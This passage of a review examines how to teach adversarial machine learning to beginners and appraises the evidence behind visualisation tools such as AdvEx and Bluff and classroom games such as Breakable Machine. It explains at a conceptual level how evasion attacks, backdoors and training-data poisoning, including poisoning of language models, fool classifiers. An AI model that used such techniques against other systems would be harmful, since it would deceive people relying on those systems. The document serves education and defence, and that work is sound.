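Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, describe an experiment by Kaminski and colleagues. Undergraduates learned an arithmetic with three elements, which works like a clock with three hours. Some learned it from a flag, a square and a circle, with rules for combining them. Others learned it from cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full, and had to work out what was left over when the cups were combined. Two cups that were each two-thirds full, for example, left one-third.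 Both groups learned the rules about equally well, scoring 80% with shapes and 76% with cups. They then had to work out a new game that followed the same rules but used pictures of objects such as a vase. Students who had learned with shapes scored 76%, and those who had learned with cups scored 44%. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that concrete examples obstruct transfer.

De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, repeated the experiment with Belgian undergraduates. They objected that the new game was abstract, because the vase and the other pictures were unrelated to the rules. They got nearly the same result on that game, but when they tested students on slices of pizza, those who had learned from cups did better.

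Trninic and colleagues argued that the cups were a bad example. In this arithmetic, one element behaves like zero, so combining it with anything changes nothing. Kaminski and colleagues had used the full cup as this element. Students therefore had to accept that two full cups make one full cup. They also had to accept that one-third plus two-thirds makes a full cup, as in ordinary addition, even though the structure required the answer to be zero. Trninic and colleagues replaced the full cup with an empty one and gave every task the same background story, a children's game from another country. They tested 76 Swiss undergraduates, none of them studying mathematics or computer science. Students who learned from cups scored 95% on the rules, against 70% for those who learned from shapes, and the gap on the abstract game almost disappeared.

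| Study and type of new task | Score after learning from shapes | Score after learning from cups |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues, abstract task | 76% | 44% |
| De Bock and colleagues, abstract task | 75% | 50% |
| De Bock and colleagues, concrete task | 73% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues, abstract task | 78% | 73% |
| Trninic and colleagues, concrete task | 90% | 95% |
| Trninic and colleagues, formal number system | 70% | 78% |

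Trninic and colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not tell which change mattered most, though they suspected it was the cup. They also noted that both earlier teams had left out students who scored below chance on the rules. In their own data, only students who had learned from shapes scored that low, so excluding them would have made the shapes look more effective. All three experiments tested university students on one small piece of mathematics, and none shows what would work with fourteen-year-olds. But the cup was familiar and easy to picture and still encouraged the wrong intuition, a problem that could arise in any subject.

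In *Concreteness fading in mathematic and science instruction*, Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues (2014) recommend concreteness fading, in which the teacher starts with concrete materials and moves to abstract ones in gradual, explicit steps. Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning* summarises a 2015 experiment by Fyfe, McNeil and Borjas on children learning mathematics. The children who saw only abstract materials did worse on the early practice problems, and those who saw only concrete materials had the lowest scores on the transfer test. The fading group did well on both.

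There is also evidence against mixing concrete and abstract examples. According to The Psychologist, students in Kaminski's research who learned only from abstract symbols outperformed those who had both. If the mixture included the full cup, the flaw in that example may explain the result.

A lesson on evasion could apply fading to the arithmetic of small changes. Pupils start with 25 grey cards, each marked with a weight of +1 or −1. They multiply each card's brightness by its weight and add up the results. They must then lower the total by making every card either 0.1 lighter or 0.1 darker. Choosing the right direction for each card lowers the total by 2.5, while tossing a coin for each card typically moves it by about 0.5. With 100 cards, the changes are 10 and 1. Pupils can then work out the general rule that, with n inputs, choosing changes the total about √n times as much as tossing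 coins. For a small colour photograph, this gives the earlier factor of 55.

The cards show why the direction of each change matters, which a two-dimensional drawing of a boundary cannot do. Anyone can see a change of 0.1 on a grey card, so pupils don't meet an imperceptible attack until the last step, when they see that a much smaller change is enough with thousands of inputs. Fading supports the order of this lesson, but whether the lesson would work in a classroom is a guess.

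### Trying a problem before the explanation

In all these experiments, students received rules or training before they had to solve anything alone. In productive failure, by contrast, students first try a problem they do not yet know how to solve, and the teacher then explains the concept by building on their attempts. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a 2012 study of 133 ninth-grade pupils in Singapore. Some of the pupils worked in groups and had forty minutes to invent a formula for identifying the most consistent of three footballers from twenty years of goal totals. Each group produced about six solutions on average, and none found standard deviation, the usual measure. Their teacher then compared the attempts and taught the standard method. The other pupils had the same teacher but learned the method first.

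Both groups could calculate standard deviation about equally well afterwards. The pupils who had tried first were better at explaining why the formula works and at applying the idea to a related problem they hadn't been taught. The study compared existing classes instead of assigning pupils at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis, which Kapur and Roll summarise, pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Trying problems before learning the method improved conceptual understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first scored above about 64% of those who learned the method first. The benefit rose to as much as 0.58 standard deviations when lessons closely followed the principles of productive failure. The meta-analysis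 found no reliable difference in how well students carried out procedures.

These effects are substantial for a change in the order of a lesson, but the evidence has limits. Kapur developed the method and co-wrote the meta-analysis. About half of the comparisons did not randomly assign students to groups, and nearly three-quarters concerned mathematics or physics. For children in grades two to five, the average slightly favoured teaching first, as it did for skills not tied to one subject. The method therefore looks more promising for explaining to secondary pupils how an attack works than for teaching young children a general caution about AI. *Investigating the Use of Productive Failure as a Design Paradigm* (2024), which concerns beginners learning the programming language Python, describes research on the method in computing as in its infancy and calls for more experiments.

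Kapur and Roll stress that not every failure is productive. Students need a problem that allows several approaches, requires little calculation and lets them make partial progress, and they must be able to judge their own attempts. Changing a photograph's pixels by hand until a classifier gives the wrong label would be a poor choice, because most attempts would barely change the classifier's score and students would learn little from them.

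Backdoors suit the method better. A teacher could describe two digit classifiers with clean accuracies of 90.1% and 89.8%, say that one has a backdoor, and ask pupils to design a test that would find it. They might suggest using more images, checking each digit separately or reading the training data. For each suggestion, the teacher could explain what the test measures and why it could miss a trigger that appears in none of the test images.

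*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a working paper that pooled 118 comparisons between preparatory activities, found no significant difference between problem solving with and without structured help. This gives a teacher no strong reason to withhold a hint from a pupil who is stuck on a first attempt, though it does not show that help is useless.

### When a model contradicts the learner

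A wrong answer from a model can prompt learning in a similar way. *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) presents the design of a classroom game about fooling image classifiers. It uses the term "expectation mismatch" for a model's output contradicting what the user expected, and calls this a key moment in learning about AI because it sends learners back to the training data to find out why. The paper does not test this claim.

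Other research partly supports this. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, participants read about an automated text classifier in various situations and chose the explanation they would want. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* describes children watching an AI system make mistakes on puzzles they found easy. They laughed, then became curious, asked the system for its reasoning, and found that its explanations often did not match its answers. The children were observed without a comparison group, and their curiosity does not necessarily mean they understood the system.

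It helps to ask learners for predictions before a demonstration, because a model's behavior can contradict their expectations only if they have some. Crouch et al. (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, found that students who passively watched physics demonstrations understood the concepts no better than students who had not seen them. Students who predicted the outcome first understood significantly more. Northeastern University's *Effective In-Class Demonstrations* cites a 2013 study by Miller and colleagues in which about 40% of students could not correctly recall the outcome of a demonstration the next day.

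Before showing the altered panda, a teacher could have pupils write down which label they expect the classifier to give and how confident they expect it to be. Many would probably expect "panda" or an uncertain answer, but the classifier answers "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Pupils may explain a surprising result wrongly. They may decide that the speckle hides a gibbon or, if flipping labels has little effect on a random forest, that poisoning doesn't work. The teacher therefore has to explain what happened, just as productive failure depends on the instruction that follows the attempt.

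### Bruner's claim and a test for simplifications

In *The Process of Education* (1960), the psychologist Jerome Bruner hypothesized that any subject can be taught to any child, at any stage of development, in some "intellectually honest form". This idea encourages teachers to simplify but gives them no way to judge when a simple version has become dishonest.

One way to decide whether a simplification is acceptable is to ask whether learners would still correctly predict how a real system behaves. From the nearest-average classifier, pupils may correctly predict that poisoned training data can make a model mislabel an ordinary input. But they may also wrongly predict that poisoning a language model trained on twenty times as much text takes twenty times as many poisoned documents.

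Every simplification fails for some question, so the test is useful only for questions the lesson is likely to raise. A pupil can also guess correctly or be right for the wrong reason, so it is worth asking for several predictions and the reasoning behind them. Teachers must check the predictions against a real model, or published results on one, because a teaching tool that shares the simplification will make the pupil's mistake look correct.

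A common illustration of evasion shows a cartoon panda covered in obvious speckle and labelled "gibbon". A pupil would get some predictions right from it, expecting that the attacker changed the picture and not the model, and that the original photograph would keep its correct label.

Other predictions would probably be wrong. A pupil who knows only the cartoon would say that people can see when someone has attacked a picture. That is often true of changes of 8/255 when people are looking for them, but false of the original panda. The pupil may also expect the classifier to have low confidence, because people feel less sure about pictures that are hard to see. The most serious error is that the pupil would likely think any speckle of the same strength would work, and so miss that the attacker calculates the pattern. The upside-down patterns that Elsayed and colleagues tried were just as strong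 as the originals but rarely changed a network's answer.

Like the full cup, the speckle fails because it encourages a familiar intuition that gives the wrong rule. A teacher can keep it with two additions. The first is a caption giving the magnification of the enlarged pattern, which should appear next to the altered photograph at its true strength. The second is a third photograph with random speckle of that same strength, whose label the class predicts before the teacher runs the classifier.

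## Quiz-based tests of interactive attack visualisations

The printed panda example shows one photograph at one perturbation size. On an interactive web page, a learner can choose the photograph, change ε and see how the classifier responds. Researchers have built such pages since 2017, often for beginners, but have mostly demonstrated the software as evidence that it teaches. You et al. went further with AdvEx by giving learners a quiz before and after they used it.

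### Digits, neurons and stop signs

Norton and Qi (2017) modelled *Adversarial-Playground* on TensorFlow Playground, a website many teachers use to show how neural networks learn. The user picks a handwritten digit and an attack, then sets the attack's strength with a slider. The page shows the original and altered digits side by side, each above a bar chart of the classifier's scores for the ten labels. In one example, the classifier labels an altered digit "5" although it still looks like a 6.

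Norton and Qi wrote that the page helps non-experts understand why an adversarial example can fool a classifier, but they tested only the software. Drawing the images in the user's browser instead of on the server cut the average wait from 4.8 seconds to 3.3. A faster version of one attack took under half a second per digit, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for the original, and fooled the classifier about as often. Speed matters to anyone using a slider, but users looking at two digits with two bar charts can see only that the scores changed, and still have to work out why.

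You et al. had this page in mind when they warned that visible changes to digits could make learners overconfident about spotting attacks. Norton and Qi proposed adding photographs later. The AdvEx study did not measure this overconfidence, but it would be easy to test. One group of learners would see attacked digits and another would see attacked photographs. Both groups would then predict how many of 20 new photographs they could correctly sort into altered and unaltered, before sorting them.

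A page can also show what happens inside the model. A neural network contains many small units called neurons, each of which responds most strongly to certain features of an image. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) draws these neurons as a graph. The user chooses an image's true label and the label the attacker wants the model to give it, such as giant panda and armadillo. Green neurons matter only for pandas, blue ones only for armadillos and orange ones for both, while red neurons become important only under attack. Hovering over a neuron shows image patches that activate it strongly. In the panda example, the attack activated a neuron that responds to brown birds, whose small round bodies look more like an armadillo than a panda does. That in turn activated neurons for scales and bumps.

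When Das and colleagues attacked photographs of diamondback snakes to make the network classify them as vine snakes, Bluff also showed a difference that is hard to guess from the pictures: the weaker attack used 28 red neurons and the stronger one only 9. Some of the 28 responded to spider legs or car hoods. The weak attack apparently worked by adding up many small, unrelated cues, much as the weighted sum adds up many small changes in brightness.

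You and colleagues group Bluff with tools that show attacks only on individual images. This is a little unfair, because its graph summarises the network's typical response to hundreds of images. Bluff is limited for beginners because it covers only one network and its graph means little to anyone who doesn't know what a layer of neurons is. The network doesn't label its neurons, so "brown bird" is a person's interpretation of some image patches. Researchers and students who tried Bluff liked it, and Das and colleagues planned to run user studies.

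Kenny Song, a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, made adversarial.js for a wider public. It runs entirely in the browser, so a school would not have to install anything or rent a server. TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool* describes using it to make a model classify a stop sign as a 120 km/h speed-limit sign. The user chooses a model, an image, a target label and an attack, then clicks a button to run the attack. Many attempts fail, and some only lower the model's confidence in the right answer.

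Those failures are useful in a lesson, because a demonstrator who prepares examples in advance will usually leave them out. But a learner who tries five images still doesn't know how often the attack works, and their impression of it depends heavily on which tool the teacher picked. In *AdvAttackVis*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a different attack on 2,075 handwritten digits, and it failed on only seven. Even on those seven, the classifier's confidence fell from 100% to 73% or less.

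### AdvEx from the learner's side

AdvEx grew out of a course project at the University of Waterloo. Guo, Tse and colleagues mapped 100 small photographs before and after an attack in *FGSM Explainer*, and assessed the map by describing how an imaginary expert might use it. For AdvEx, You and colleagues began by interviewing three people who had studied attacks and three who taught them. None of the six had used a visualisation of an attack. The interviewees wanted learners to see single images as well as the whole dataset, swap in other attacks and models, compare models, vary ε, and follow an attack step by step. One teacher pointed out that comparing two pictures doesn't explain why the model gets the second one wrong.

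AdvEx opens with a short guided tour, then gives the learner a slider with four settings. For the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack worked by hand earlier, the settings are ε = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The learner chooses one and clicks the attack button, and the rest of the screen updates. A single picture can show only one combination of damage and visibility, but the slider lets the learner compare several. The 0.03 setting is close to the 8/255 change that viewers usually spotted in the bird photographs when they were looking for tampering. The software prepares the attacked photographs beforehand, so the learner cannot try settings in between.

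AdvEx shows two small bar charts above the slider, one for each of two models. Each chart has a bar for clean accuracy and a bar for accuracy under attack, and the second bar's height changes with the slider. The bars correct the impression left by a few striking examples and show how often each model is wrong without an attack. You et al. loaded two pairs of models. The models in one pair differed in the number of layers, and the other pair was an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one of the same design. The bars are probably the easiest part of AdvEx for a non-specialist to read, but they cannot show whether a model has a backdoor because AdvEx covers only evasion.

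The middle of the screen shows two maps of coloured dots, again one per model. Each dot represents a photograph. Its left half has the colour of the correct label, and its right half has the colour of the model's answer. Photographs that the model represents in similar ways should lie close together. During an attack, the dots move and some right halves change colour. For example, the dot for an airplane turns from all red to half red and half orange when the model misclassifies it as an automobile. The learner can select a group of dots and follow it as ε increases, which makes it easy to see that the same attack succeeds on some photographs and fails on others.

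The dots are less good at showing which mistakes the attack caused. A dot with two colours at ε = 0.02 may already have had them at ε = 0, before the attack, and some of the experts who later tried AdvEx found this confusing. A teacher can address this by having learners first note which dots have two colours at ε = 0. Scattered errors can also disappear when the learner zooms out. To avoid clutter, AdvEx divides the map into a grid and shows one photograph per square, chosen from those with the model's most common answer there. If the model answers "airplane" for eight photographs in a square and "automobile" for two, the dot on screen is one of the eight.

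Clicking a dot opens the single-image view, which shows the original photograph, the attacker's pattern and the altered photograph. An animation slides the first two together and fades them into the third. The learner can enlarge the photographs, compare them side by side, and see the model's confidence in all ten labels before and after the attack. Showing the pattern separately answers the complaint that two identical-looking photographs of a panda prove nothing. But it could also lead learners to think that any speckle would fool the model, and AdvEx has no button for adding random speckle of the same strength. You et al. suggest extending the tool to random noise to study poor image quality. For beginners, random noise would be more useful as a comparison with the attack.

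The step-by-step view best prevents that mistake because it shows where the pattern comes from. Short explanations appear one at a time, from feeding the photograph into the model to adding the calculated pattern, and learners can choose a different photograph. One participant in the quiz study still wanted more detail about how the attack uses gradients.

### What a flat map can distort

The maps require more caution than the other views because they distort some distances. AdvEx compresses the long list of numbers that the model computes for each photograph just before choosing a label into two coordinates. Three points on a flat map can all be equally far from one another, but four cannot, so a map of ten equally different groups must place some closer together than others.

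A map that shows only some of the numbers a model computes can misrepresent an attack. Suppose a model computes three numbers for each photograph and labels it "airplane" whenever the third is positive. If an attack moves a photograph from (4, 1, 0.1) to (4, 1, −0.1), the label changes, but the dot doesn't move on a map of the first two numbers. Moving the photograph to (1, 4, 0.1) instead would shift the dot across the map without changing the label.

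AdvEx offers two standard methods of compression, and both can mislead in this way. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most, which are not necessarily the directions that decide the label. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it makes the gaps between distant groups unreliable, and its maps vary from run to run. To reduce this variation, You and colleagues average several runs, but averaging cannot restore information that the compression has discarded. Guo and colleagues had already admitted that their map was an incomplete picture of the data.

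People read distances from these maps anyway. Ding and colleagues point to two handwritten 5s that are close together on their t-SNE map before an attack and far apart after it, and conclude that the attack greatly changed the features the model extracts. That gap is weak evidence for their conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. In AdvEx, the colours of the dots are reliable because they come from the full model, but the dots' movement is only suggestive. A lesson for school pupils could omit the maps without losing much.

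### What the quizzes measured

You et al. recruited 12 people aged 21 to 31 from a local university, in fields including computer science, data science and transportation engineering. All had completed at least one machine-learning project, with a median of 2.5 projects. They rated their experience with machine learning at a median of 4 out of 7 and their experience with attacks at a median of 1. None met the definition of a non-specialist used here.

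Each person first took a nine-question quiz, with four questions on basic machine learning and five on material that AdvEx teaches. They then had five minutes for the tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore the fast gradient sign method, knowing that another quiz would follow. The ten people in the main analysis used AdvEx for about 16 minutes on average. The second quiz repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones on material from AdvEx. Participants received $15, and the top three scorers another $10. You et al. wrote the questions with a researcher who had helped invent a leading form of adversarial training.

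They excluded two people who got fewer than half of the basic questions right on the first quiz, and reported the results with and without them.

| Questions | Before (10 people) | After (10 people) | Before (all 12) | After (all 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic machine learning (4 in each quiz) | 85% | 82.5% | 75% | 77.1% |
| Taught by AdvEx (5 before, 15 after) | 50% | 93.3% | 51.7% | 90% |
| Whole quiz (9 before, 19 after) | 65.6% | 91.1% | 62.0% | 87.3% |

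The ten participants made a large gain on the taught questions, which would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.00011). The exact size of the gain is uncertain with so few people, and the published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 58 percentage points.

Nobody answered the ten new questions beforehand, and they may have been easier, which complicates the comparison. But they cannot account for the whole gain. The ten people made 10 errors in 150 answers, a score of 93.3%. Even if all 10 errors were on the five repeated questions, the score on those questions would still have risen from 50% to 80%.

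The participants had also seen those five questions before opening AdvEx, so they knew what to look for, and they had a cash incentive to find it. Extra effort alone would probably have raised scores on the basic questions too, but those stayed flat, although at 85% they had little room to rise. Most likely, people with some machine-learning experience learned facts about the attack in about a quarter of an hour. They took the second quiz in the same session, so the study did not measure what they remembered a week later.

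You and colleagues also say that AdvEx works for people without basic machine-learning knowledge, because the gain remained significant when they put the two excluded people back in. But the other ten of those 12 people are the same ones as before, so the claim depends on the two. Subtracting the other ten's answers from the totals shows that the two together got 6 of 10 taught questions right before using AdvEx and 22 of 30 afterwards, a rise from 60% to 73%. Their score on basic machine learning rose from 2 out of 8 to 4 out of 8. Both had reported finishing a machine-learning project, and the basic questions doubled as a check on attention, so they may have been careless rather than lacking the knowledge. Their results are no evidence of how well AdvEx would work for a history teacher or a fourteen-year-old.

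Participants gave AdvEx a median rating of 6 out of 7 for learning, engagement and enjoyment, and all 12 said they would recommend it. The least engaged, who gave it a 4 for engagement, wanted to write code.

### What the experts added

You and colleagues also interviewed seven experts on attacks, six of whom had taught the subject. Each spent up to 30 minutes on the fast gradient sign method and another 30 on a black-box attack, trying both on four models and thinking aloud. All seven approved of AdvEx. One noticed that deeper networks don't necessarily resist attacks better, and that the confidence bars show the black-box attack pushing photographs only just past the boundary between labels. Two asked for a side-by-side view of the same model at two perturbation sizes.

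These comments are good evidence about the software but weaker evidence about beginners, because the experts already understood the attacks and were guessing what a learner would find clear. Two of them had also taken part in the interviews that set the design goals, so they were partly judging their own advice. You et al. then sorted the comments under those same goals, plus usability, which is better suited to confirming a design than to finding its flaws.

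### The missing comparison group

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the interactive graphics. AdvEx also includes a written introduction to attacks, and a motivated student expecting a quiz could learn a good deal from 16 minutes of reading.

You et al. give several reasons for not comparing AdvEx with another tool or with ordinary teaching. They say Adversarial-Playground would be an unfair comparison because it offers only a fraction of what one AdvEx view does, and that Bluff has a different purpose because it shows the behaviour of individual neurons. They left out ordinary teaching because AdvEx is meant to supplement it, not replace it, and because earlier evaluations of machine-learning visualisations were run in much the same way.

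The point about Bluff is fair, but the argument about Adversarial-Playground is not, because a teacher would want a comparison with a simpler tool. If two pictures and a bar chart taught as much, the maps and animations would be unnecessary. The medical simulators described earlier show that a simpler tool can teach as much. The argument about ordinary teaching supports a different comparison, between a class that gets a lesson plus AdvEx and one that gets the same lesson plus equal time with a good handout.

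Later studies have not supplied the missing test. Ding and colleagues intended their work partly for beginners but offered only a worked case. Jin and Chen (2024) built an interactive system for people who test models against attacks, and *VATRA* (You and Zhao, 2025) is for practitioners who weigh accuracy against resistance to attack. Kakkad and colleagues worked with students, but they used contest challenges and evaluated them with a survey.

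### A trial with real beginners

A better experiment would recruit pupils of about fourteen who have never studied machine learning. All would first have the same short lesson on labels, test sets and confidence. The researchers would then randomly assign each pupil to one of two versions of a 30-minute activity. One version would have the slider, the accuracy bars, the single-image view and the step-by-step explanation. The other would have the same text, with still pictures and accuracy figures for each slider setting, so that the groups would differ almost only in whether they could interact with the attack. A third group could use the interactive version with the maps added, to test whether the maps help or confuse pupils.

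The test should take place away from the software and use a model and photographs that the pupils haven't seen. It could include questions such as these:

- A classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 40% under attack. It mislabels one attacked photograph. Can you be sure that the attack caused this mistake?
- One copy of a photograph has a calculated pattern added and another has random speckle of the same strength. Which copy is more likely to get a new label, and why?
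- The model is 99% confident in its answer. What does that tell you about whether the answer is right?

Pupils should have to explain their answers, and the markers should not know which version of the visualisation each pupil used. Two quizzes of equal difficulty, with half the pupils taking each one first, would avoid repeating questions or adding new ones at the end. A third quiz a month later would measure what they remembered.

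The trial would have to be much larger than the AdvEx study. It would need about 64 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 12 people split into two groups of six, it would reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which are rare in education. Schools may prefer to give a whole class the same version, which would require more pupils because classmates tend to score alike. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, each group would need about nine classes of 25.

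## Classroom games in which learners fool an image classifier

AdvEx's testers were adults who had already built machine-learning models, but several games let beginners, including children, attack a classifier with a pen, a hat or a kitchen glass. The Scratch Foundation's *Scratch and AI*, a set of ten activity cards for a popular children's programming platform, includes one called "Fool the AI". Nearly all the information about these games comes from their designers. Their reports show that the games can run in an ordinary browser, but provide little evidence about what pupils learn.

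### Breakable Machine

Hilke and colleagues designed the game Breakable Machine for pupils aged 10 to 15 and presented it at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in Singapore in January 2026. Pupils try to spoof an image classifier, fooling it with physical objects, clothing or backgrounds instead of calculated pixel changes. The teacher projects a QR code, the pupils join on their phones, and the teacher picks a target label such as "doctor" or "bear". Pupils work alone or in small groups, watching the model's confidence in that label as they put on eyeglasses, change the lighting or hold things up to the camera. A projected leaderboard shows each pupil's highest score and the picture that produced it. The teacher can hide the scores and leave the pictures up as hints.

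The classifier is MobileNet V2, a neural network small enough to run on a phone. Hilke and colleagues started with a version already trained on other pictures and fine-tuned it separately for each challenge, training it further on that challenge's labels. During play, the teacher can unlock the training photographs and a heat map of the image regions that influenced the score.

Pupils' pictures travel directly from their phones to the teacher's device, and the software deletes them when the session ends. The phones download only the app and the labelled training images. No identifiable picture leaves the classroom through the game, but the pupils' faces appear on the projector, where a classmate could photograph them. If a pupil dislikes this, the teacher could let them point the camera at an object instead.

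Hilke and colleagues expect pupils to know what training data, labels, predictions and confidence are before playing Breakable Machine. They recommend playing it within a longer project in which pupils train their own classifiers. No programming is necessary.

Hilke and colleagues described their August 2025 preprint as "technical, non-empirical" and left the measurement of learning to future work. The version published in March 2026 also leaves it to future work, and no results seem to have appeared since. The game belongs to Generation AI, a Finnish research programme. *AI education in Finland* (Tedre, 2026) reports that the programme developed its tools with 12 teachers and more than 200 children. By the summer of 2026, people had used the tools more than 200,000 times in over 50 countries, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Europe's best AI literacy initiative for education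 comes from Finland* (2026). That count covers several tools and doesn't measure learning.

The same group has also tested a tool for training a small language model in a browser. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) asked 162 students on an introductory computer science course, before and after they used the tool, why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The students' explanations shifted from treating the model like a person towards reasoning about its data. This is encouraging for short practical activities, but the students were training a model, not attacking one, and they were older than the pupils Breakable Machine is for.

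### A glass labelled "astronaut"

In one of Hilke and colleagues' examples, the camera shows an empty drinking glass, and the classifier labels it "astronaut" with high confidence. Every astronaut photograph in the training data view includes a round glass visor, which Hilke and colleagues suggest might be the reason.

This is plausible because training favours any feature that separates one label from the others, and a visor that appears in every astronaut photograph does this well. If the other photographs contain no round glass objects, the network has no examples from which to learn that such an object can be something else. The visor is a reasonable clue to an astronaut, but the network may be relying on it too heavily.

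The astronaut photographs may share other features too, such as white suits or dark backgrounds, and the glass itself is round, transparent and shiny. Looking at the training data cannot show which of these the network used. Pupils can investigate by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | What it suggests if the "astronaut" score stays high |
|---|---|
| Take the glass away and leave the background | The background may be responsible |
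| Replace the glass with a round, opaque plate | Roundness may matter more than transparency |
| Replace the glass with a clear, square container | Transparency or shine may matter more than roundness |
| Hold up a printed picture of an astronaut without a helmet | The network can also use something other than the visor |

Each test needs several tries, because the lighting and camera angle also affect the score. The leaderboard keeps only each pupil's best result, which makes this variation easy to overlook. If one attempt in twenty scored above 90% by luck, a class of 25 making four attempts each would produce about five lucky results. The teacher could ask the top scorers to repeat their tricks three times before the class tries to explain them.

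Some beginners do run tests like these. In *Explainability via Interactivity* (2021), design students used a phone tool that drew heat maps over pictures of their surroundings. Sometimes they just collected impressive or funny results, but they also guessed how lighting, perspective or nearby objects had affected an answer, or took several varied pictures to test a guess. Ten-year-olds might need more prompting to do more than collect funny results.

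### What a heat map can show

Breakable Machine's heat map is a class activation map. Near the end of its calculation, the network represents the picture as a 7-by-7 grid of positions, and the software calculates how strongly each position supports the chosen label. In an example for "doctor", the map highlights a white shirt, a pen in the pocket and a shoestring, which presumably stands in for a stethoscope.

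The map is coarse, even though its colours look smooth. MobileNet V2 usually takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position in the map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The value for a square also depends on pixels outside it. The map might show that the top of the glass mattered, but it couldn't distinguish the rim from a reflection just below it.

Heat maps are most useful for questioning a wrong explanation. If a pupil thinks a hat caused a high score but the brightest squares are on a bookshelf in the background, the class should test the bookshelf. Hilke and colleagues mention a real case in which automated job-interview systems scored applicants higher if they wore eyeglasses or had a bookshelf behind them.

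A bright square doesn't show which property of the object the network used or prove that removing the object would change the label. The map also covers only one label, whereas confidence depends on the scores for all of them. If a pupil covers a brown coat that had raised the score for "bear", confidence in "astronaut" can rise even if the support for "astronaut" hasn't changed anywhere in the picture.

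Some evidence suggests that children can learn from such maps. In *Using explainability to help children understand Gender Bias in AI*, 78 children aged 10 to 14 used a teaching platform with a related type of heat map, and their understanding of bias improved significantly. The study concerned gender bias in training data, so it supports using heat maps to discuss unintended cues but provides little evidence about teaching attacks.

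### What spoofing leaves out

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to divide 100% confidence among them, even when none fits. Suppose the labels are doctor, bear and astronaut, and their raw scores for a picture are 1, 1 and 5. The usual conversion gives "astronaut" about 96% confidence. Raw scores of −5, −5 and −1 give the same 96%, because the conversion uses only the differences between scores. A picture with these lower scores may look like nothing on the list, and "astronaut" may just be the least bad label.

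A high score in the game can therefore have several causes. A pupil in a white shirt with a makeshift stethoscope may look like a doctor, and a person might choose the same label. The list may have no correct label for an empty glass. In the panda attack, by contrast, the right label was available and GoogLeNet had chosen it before the change. To tell these cases apart, a teacher could ask a classmate to label each winning picture from the same list, with "none of these" as an extra choice. If the classmate picks a listed label that differs from the classifier's, the classifier has probably made a real mistake.

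The game is still a good way to teach that a classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Pupils can see a high percentage for "astronaut" next to an object that obviously isn't one. They should also know that high percentages are routine, and that the same percentage can mean different things on different models. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier tested in *ADS-C* (2026) had a median confidence above 99.999%, so 99% would have been low for it. Another classifier, with 100 labels, had a median of 99.4%.

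Pupils can also learn that models use cues their developers did not intend, and can look for the source of those cues in the training photographs. The teacher can then introduce poisoning simply by asking what would happen if someone secretly added pictures of drinking glasses labelled "astronaut".

Spoofing puts no limit on how much a pupil can change the picture. Holding a glass in front of a camera may replace most of the image, whereas the panda attack made an imperceptible change to its picture. Pupils who have only played the game may therefore expect every attack to look strange and believe that a person checking the pictures would catch it. They also don't see how thousands of tiny changes add up to fool the classifier.

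The game only partly shows how an attacker searches for a successful change. Pupils watch the confidence score and keep whatever raises it, much as a black-box attacker might, but they guess at a few large changes rather than calculating them. The exercise with grey cards could fill this gap after the game, when pupils have already seen a classifier fail and can learn how someone could calculate a change that makes it fail.

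Spoofing is quick and resembles some real attacks, such as putting stickers on stop signs. It makes a good introduction to evasion as long as the teacher explains that attackers can also make changes too small to see.

### Erase Your Face

Players of Breakable Machine try to obtain a particular label, whereas users of *Erase Your Face* try to avoid recognition. Young producers at YR Media, an American organisation that produces journalism with young people, made this web page with Stanford University's design school. The user draws over a supplied photograph of a face, and Amazon's Rekognition service compares the result with a collection of AI-generated faces. The page shows any match with a similarity score of at least 80%. Users don't upload pictures of themselves, which avoids the problem of projecting pupils' faces.

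This is face matching, so the system can return no match, unlike a classifier that must choose from a fixed list. How much of the face a user has to cover depends on the cut-off, the lowest similarity score that counts as a match. A drawing that scores 85% is recognised when the cut-off is 80% but not when it is 99%, the level Amazon recommended for many police uses. A class could discuss who sets the cut-off and whether mistaken matches or missed ones do more harm.

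*Understanding AI* (Gurn, Kirtman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the wider project through surveys, observations, interviews and focus groups. One of the young producers had expected hiding a face to be easy and found it very hard. A science teacher assumed that covering the eyes would be enough, but learned that hiding a face from the system also meant covering the nose, mouth and chin.

The same teacher also concluded that many photographs on social media were producing matches without people's informed consent. That may happen elsewhere, but the activity couldn't support this conclusion because its page compares drawings with artificial faces. A high-school pupil came away liking AI a little more because it might help to investigate crimes, although the page has long warnings about surveillance and racial bias.

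These individual comments do not show how often people misunderstand the page. The project's surveys of young people from 2019 to 2021 also cannot show whether it changed their understanding. Gurn and colleagues warn against treating differences between years as effects, because most respondents each year were new and nobody matched individual answers over time.

The page also covers facial recognition's higher error rates for darker-skinned people, but pupils cannot discover this by drawing on a few photographs. They would need to test many faces from each group and count the errors in each.

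### iNNk and what its players believed

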